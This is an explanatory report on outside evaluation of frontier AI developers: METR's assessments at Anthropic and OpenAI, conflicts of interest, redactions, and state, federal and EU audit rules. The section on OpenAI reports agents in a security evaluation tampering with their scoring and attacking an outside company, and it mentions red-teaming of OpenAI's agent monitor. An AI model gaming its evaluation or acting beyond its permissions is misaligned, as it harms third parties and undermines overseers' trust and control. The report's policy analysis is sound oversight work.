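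| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the score used to rise by 10 points a year (an invented figure), the main estimate implies that it now rises by about 19, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 28. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range in the second row better reflects how much the benchmarks can establish.

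Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offered for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Most of the team settled on a rate of about two. The members drew on interviews and confidential data as well as the index, but their judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, as Lorica stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A model can improve quickly at problems with a clear answer while making less progress at deciding which problems are worth studying.

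METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in the rate of progress by October 2026. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

### The early-warning threshold

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

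METR used data in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The correction was useful because, although both phrases can describe 1.97, the public wording, "less than two", suggests a clear pass when the evidence was too close to call. Such a result would be inconclusive under Bhardwaj's rule for testing AI agents.

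METR's main estimate does not show that Anthropic's public statement was false, because METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. On METR's rough figures, progress was 2 times the earlier rate and would have been 1.2 times that rate without AI's added contribution, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. AI was probably already helping in the earlier period, which would make the factor somewhat higher.

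Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

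In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, judging by METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

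Anthropic therefore did not concede that its models had crossed the threshold in July. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the decision, but Anthropic had the same data and might have reached the same conclusion anyway. METR could not have forced Anthropic to reach it. Even an evaluator with excellent access may be late. METR published its judgement about the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. If the pace of progress really had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much improvement as 32 weeks used to.

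### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an automated security evaluation at OpenAI interfered with its scoring and attacked an outside company. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which differed in several ways from those at Anthropic:

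| | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | August 12 to October 29 | Six days over three visits, July 29 to August 16 |
| Staff | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people | Three people |
| Evidence | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and answers from staff |
| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None, but about $400,000 of free API credits (use of OpenAI's models) |
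| Not examined | How Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities | Related incidents before and after, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

The original plan was a single two-day visit. After METR questioned how OpenAI had put together its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more complete records. METR believed this had greatly strengthened the findings. It also shows how much the first version had depended on the data OpenAI had selected.

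Three investigators had six days to review the records, or about 72 records per person per day. The records were also extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The scope is easier to criticise. Customers need to know whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, but the investigators had no mandate to check. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explain what the agents had done, and METR could do that without examining the company's response. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

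OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. They could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, apart from any removals they noted.

METR disclosed that OpenAI had commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone as well as its facts, and that METR had made some changes. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Even with this disclosure, readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

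A later engagement came closer to testing a safeguard. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### Whether embedded auditors can stay independent

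In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

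*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

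One such conflict arose during the assessment at Anthropic. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with the company and received an offer, which the person declined. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. These are sensible precautions, but an evaluator who might later want to work at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, so it avoids one of the pressures that New York's bias auditors face. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it needs access from the companies as much as a commercial auditor needs fees, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

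The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has published conclusions the companies would not have wanted. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic still gave it more access in August. This makes it hard to argue that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes, though it could still have a milder bias in what it emphasizes or chooses to ask.

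Gyges' objection about authority is stronger, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR can only publish. Midway through the 2026 assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could report this but could not insist on the check.

Legal powers would not be enough on their own, since JPMorgan's examiners had them in 2012 and still missed the warning signs. An embedded evaluator may notice more than an examiner who reads routine reports. Amodei's comparison would be more accurate if a regulator appointed the evaluators and could act on what they found.

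Until then, a company could reduce its control by letting an outside body choose its evaluators or by promising fixed terms of access. Anthropic has adopted independence criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a friendly relationship with one of them to determine the result, but Anthropic still selects them all.

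### Redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks.

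This is much better than unmarked cuts, because readers know where information is missing. But they still cannot check some of the most important findings. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outside experts cannot examine it for bottlenecks METR may have overlooked.

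Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious because, if rapid progress is the danger, publishing the methods behind it could increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy, so readers have to take the company's word for which motive led to a particular cut.

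METR had endorsed Anthropic's much smaller redactions in October 2025. This time it reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress demand the full version. That would answer most of McCandlish's objection, because a committee or regulator can check evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator could also examine the same material and report whether it agreed with METR. The public still could not see the evidence under either option, but it could rely on agreement between two organisations instead of having to trust one.

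Confidential access also creates security risks. In August, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Still, a company has some reason to withhold details that an evaluator does not need, and each additional evaluator gives attackers another target.

### Too few evaluators

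Between March and early November 2026, METR published at least ten reviews, evaluations and stress tests of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its team at Anthropic did roughly 28 person-weeks of work, which is little for a company with research of that scale and complexity. The time METR's experts spend on these two companies also leaves them less time for the others.

More money can pay for more evaluators, but AI laboratories often want to hire the people best able to judge their research. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests in addition to access, EconoTimes reported.

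Repeatable tests would let more teams share the work. If Anthropic gave a second team the benchmark scores, that team's statisticians could rerun METR's analysis and try other assumptions without spending 11 weeks at the company. The interviews are much harder to repeat, because an evaluator has to know enough about training models to recognise when a researcher's explanation is incomplete, and the company has to make the same staff available again.

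## New audit rules for AI developers in the United States and Europe

METR could study Anthropic for 11 weeks only because the company agreed. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators in California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it. The US federal government has settled for voluntary promises from six companies. The European Union requires an outside assessment of some AI products before anyone can sell them.

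### What the three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages. All three apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hospital's vendor is far too small to meet that threshold, but the company that trained the model behind its assistant might be covered.

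The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters its users or an assistant that suggests the wrong painkiller.

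Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside assessors were involved. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

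| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
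| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The reporting deadlines are short, but few incidents will trigger them. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and the developer need not report such deception if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a security evaluation, and it is unclear whether an attack like that would have to be reported.

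### Who checks the published claims

California's SB 53 does not require anyone to check whether a developer's framework is adequate. The bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer can therefore comply by accurately describing a weak practice. If it makes a materially false statement or does not follow its own framework, it breaks the law and the attorney general can seek a fine, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

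An earlier version of the California bill would have required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, its sponsors removed the audits, a maximum fine of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. New York's bill also originally required auditors, but legislators removed the requirement before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

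New York has instead set up a permanent office, DIGIT, to carry out the RAISE Act. Developers must register with the office and share its costs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. The California and Illinois laws don't include that phrase. DIGIT may also add reporting requirements without a new law.

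DIGIT's ability to judge what it receives will depend on its staff. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

New York is also founding a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The state plans to involve more than 80 researchers and give them access to a publicly supported computing project, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). This could provide some of the benefits of an audit without legally requiring one. The centre would have no commercial tie to the developers, but the RAISE Act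 gives it no right to see their internal records, so it may have to rely on published documents and whatever access developers grant.

### What an Illinois auditor must examine

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, requires each large developer to retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor has to report on:

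- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework
- any material departures from those duties, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest

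This is mainly an audit of the organisation. The Act does not require the auditor to test any models, although Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law as enabling independent inspections of AI systems. If a developer promised in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons when its safeguards are switched off, the auditor would check that the tests took place, that the right people saw the results and that the release decision took account of them. If the tests were too easy, the auditor could say so, but the developer would still have complied.

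An audit like this would catch failures that a model's test scores cannot show, such as a developer skipping a promised test to meet a launch date, or letting the product team overrule the safety team without recording why.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make leaks less likely but also make it harder to check a complicated calculation or get a second opinion. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier AI safety, so an ordinary accounting firm would have to bring in specialists.

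### Independence and payment

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

These rules prohibit the most obvious kinds of bribery, but the company under audit still chooses its auditor, as in New York City. An auditor that earns a third of its income from one AI company has good reason to keep that company happy, even if its fee for this year's report is fixed. The Act has no rule on how long an auditor may serve or how much of its income may come from one client, and no public body licenses the auditors.

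Illinois should find it easier to notice companies that ignore its audit requirement than New York City did with its rule on hiring software. The city could not tell which employers used covered software. The Illinois law covers a small number of very large companies, which have to register each year, and the state publishes a list of those that have registered.

Illinois also requires large developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting problems that an auditor might miss. Developers must give each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, unless they are accused. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

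### What happens after a bad finding

Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2028 without running a test that its framework promised. The auditor finds this in November and delivers the report in December. Several things then follow:

1. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.
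2. The attorney general can sue the developer for failing to follow its framework. The court can impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.
3. The developer decides whether to act on the auditor's recommendations.

By then the model has been in use for about ten months. The Act does not require a developer to stop a release or withdraw a model after a bad finding, and it sets no deadline for completing the audit. The largest fine for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

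Publicity may matter more than the fine, because business customers, insurers and investors could read that a developer had broken its own safety rules. But the developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text. The agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy on request, though the Act's confidentiality rules allow for the possibility that they may sometimes hold the full version. Entitling officials only to a redacted copy is a serious weakness, since they could read sensitive details without publishing them.

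The law has one indirect way to stop a release. If a developer's framework promises to withhold any model that crosses a danger threshold until its safeguards are good enough, releasing such a model without them would be illegal. The developer's own automated gate would then have legal force. However, the developer writes the promise and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, so it could apparently loosen a rule, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

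張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically blocking a model that failed an independent safety test. They had some reason to hesitate, because a test can raise a false alarm and nobody has agreed which tests should count. A company could still promise to delay the release until a named executive had answered the finding in writing, as a bank's validators might demand.

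### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

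The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
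| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |

The accord moves much faster than the Illinois law, which would not require the same companies to have an auditor for another year. It also applies beyond one state. But it is voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline.

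The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what the auditors may see, whether anyone will publish their findings, or what a company must do about a bad one. The hiring deadline falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and until a company has written those standards, its auditor has little to compare its conduct with. Since each company sets its own minimum, two companies could both pass while doing very different amounts of testing.

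Hiring an auditor may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have already let METR examine their work, but it could matter more at companies that have given outsiders less access.

### Safety committees on company boards

The board meeting in January is the weakest of the commitments, since the companies only aim to hold it. But a board committee has authority inside the company, which auditors lack. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee major model launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper, this gives the committee a power that nobody outside OpenAI had over the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

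OpenAI's published account of that update does not mention the committee. Perhaps executives did not regard a change to the chatbot's personality as a major launch. A committee can act only on what reaches it, which was also a difficulty for JPMorgan's board in 2012. The accord's plan would be more useful if the external auditor reported directly to the board committee, as financial auditors commonly do, instead of to the managers whose decisions it examines. The companies could also decide in advance which findings must go to the committee before a launch.

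### Federal tests of hacking ability

An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a separate, voluntary system for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration completed the framework for these tests by its deadline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which government security agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a classified threshold. If a participating developer's model meets the threshold, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", organisations such as infrastructure companies that get powerful models early.

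This check happens before release and examines the model itself, unlike an Illinois audit. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about real cyberattacks than most developers, and keeping the tests secret stops anyone from training a model to pass them. But the system covers only one kind of danger, developers can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible.

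The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Involving them would take extra time, which matters if the government has at most 30 days with a model.

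### A proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision, and it can fine or expel its members. An AI body would need similar powers to do more than advise developers.

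OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Elon Musk of SpaceX has suggested that companies test each other's models, including those of Chinese competitors. Rivals have the skill to find faults, but they could gain from delaying a competitor's launch, or go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment.

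Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. The Illinois law meets some of these demands by requiring publication and naming who enforces it. It does not require developers to fix what the auditor finds, unless the fault also breaks the law.

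### Two routes to the European market

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bases its rules mainly on a system's intended use and much less on the size of its developer. Before selling a high-risk system in Europe, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. This process is called conformity assessment, and Article 43 provides two main routes.

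In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the system before sale, though national authorities can investigate later.

On the other route, the provider goes to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and has access to the data used for training and testing. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. It can also examine the trained model after trying all other reasonable ways to check compliance. If the system falls short, the notified body refuses the certificate and the provider cannot legally sell the system.

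| Use | Route |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, migration, courts | Self-assessment |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | Self-assessment if the provider has fully applied official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The assessment required by product law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

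Hiring software therefore needs an outside audit in New York City but only a self-assessment in Europe. The European assessment covers far more than selection rates, including how the provider chose its data and how people can override the system, but the provider conducting it benefits from a favourable result.

Medical products follow the stricter assessment route because European device law already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. For a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, one assessment would cover both the device law and the AI Act. A low-risk medical device that its maker may certify without a notified body does not become high-risk under this part of the AI Act merely because it contains AI.

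A provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning after sale, the provider can describe planned changes in the original assessment and then make them without a new one. The FDA accepts similar change plans.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as a developer in Illinois will choose and pay its auditor. The European arrangement has two advantages. A public authority approves and supervises notified bodies, and a refusal to certify has an automatic consequence.

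### The European dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, partly because the official standards were not ready. These standards matter particularly for biometric systems, because providers that follow them can choose self-assessment.

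The rules will apply to European hiring software a month before the Illinois audits begin. Until they apply, the AI Act does not require the software's providers to complete a conformity assessment.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a certificate from a notified body. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such a model itself, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or recall the model. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 100 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the European market, a power that the American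 state laws do not give to anyone.

### The case for compulsory audits

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a law that only requires them to publish documents depends on them to describe that evidence fairly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) argues that audits change this by requiring companies to demonstrate that their processes work as intended, not just document them. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this argument, since METR learned much more from internal records than it could have from a written report.

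A legal duty also makes access more dependable. Anthropic could drop a planned check of its computing budget halfway through METR's assessment, and METR could only report the change. An Illinois auditor who needed that information to judge compliance would have a legal claim to it. Compulsory audits also cover companies that would never volunteer, which may be the ones that most need examining.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend a flexible version of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to prescribe detailed safety practices, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which governments can use to write better laws. The report also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating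 models, because disclosure is of limited use if nobody can verify it.

### Cost, secrecy, standards and auditors

Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. If a full audit took ten times as long and each person-week cost $10,000 (both figures are invented), the bill would be $2.8 million, or about 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer that just met the threshold. The audit would also take up senior researchers' time, which might cost the company more than the fee. Small developers could struggle with this, but the laws exempt them from the main duties.

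Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an auditor's notes could help a competitor or a thief. Legislators in Illinois added protections for confidential information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to myrewind935's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Those protections address the risk of leaks fairly well, but they require the public to trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see, as it already does with METR's redacted findings.

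The lack of settled standards is the hardest problem. Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI safety. The auditor will therefore rely heavily on the developer's own framework, and companies can do better in a compliance audit by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to run five named tests before every release and another promises to carry out "appropriate evaluations". If each runs four tests, the auditor would find that the first broke its promise but probably not the second.

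Illinois could reduce this incentive by also requiring auditors to judge whether the framework is adequate, but they would need an agreed standard for adequacy. The standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose could supply one. Until then, auditors could at least list the promises in a framework that are too vague to check.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. If the six companies in the White House accord each needed 280 person-weeks of auditing a year, about 37 people working 45 weeks each could do the work. That is a manageable number, but they would have to understand how developers train and test frontier models, have no financial stake in their clients and turn down the salaries those clients could offer. The Carnegie report illustrates the difficulty, because one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Illinois legislators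 postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives universities and audit firms an extra year to train people, whereas the accord's signatories have less than four weeks to find an auditor.
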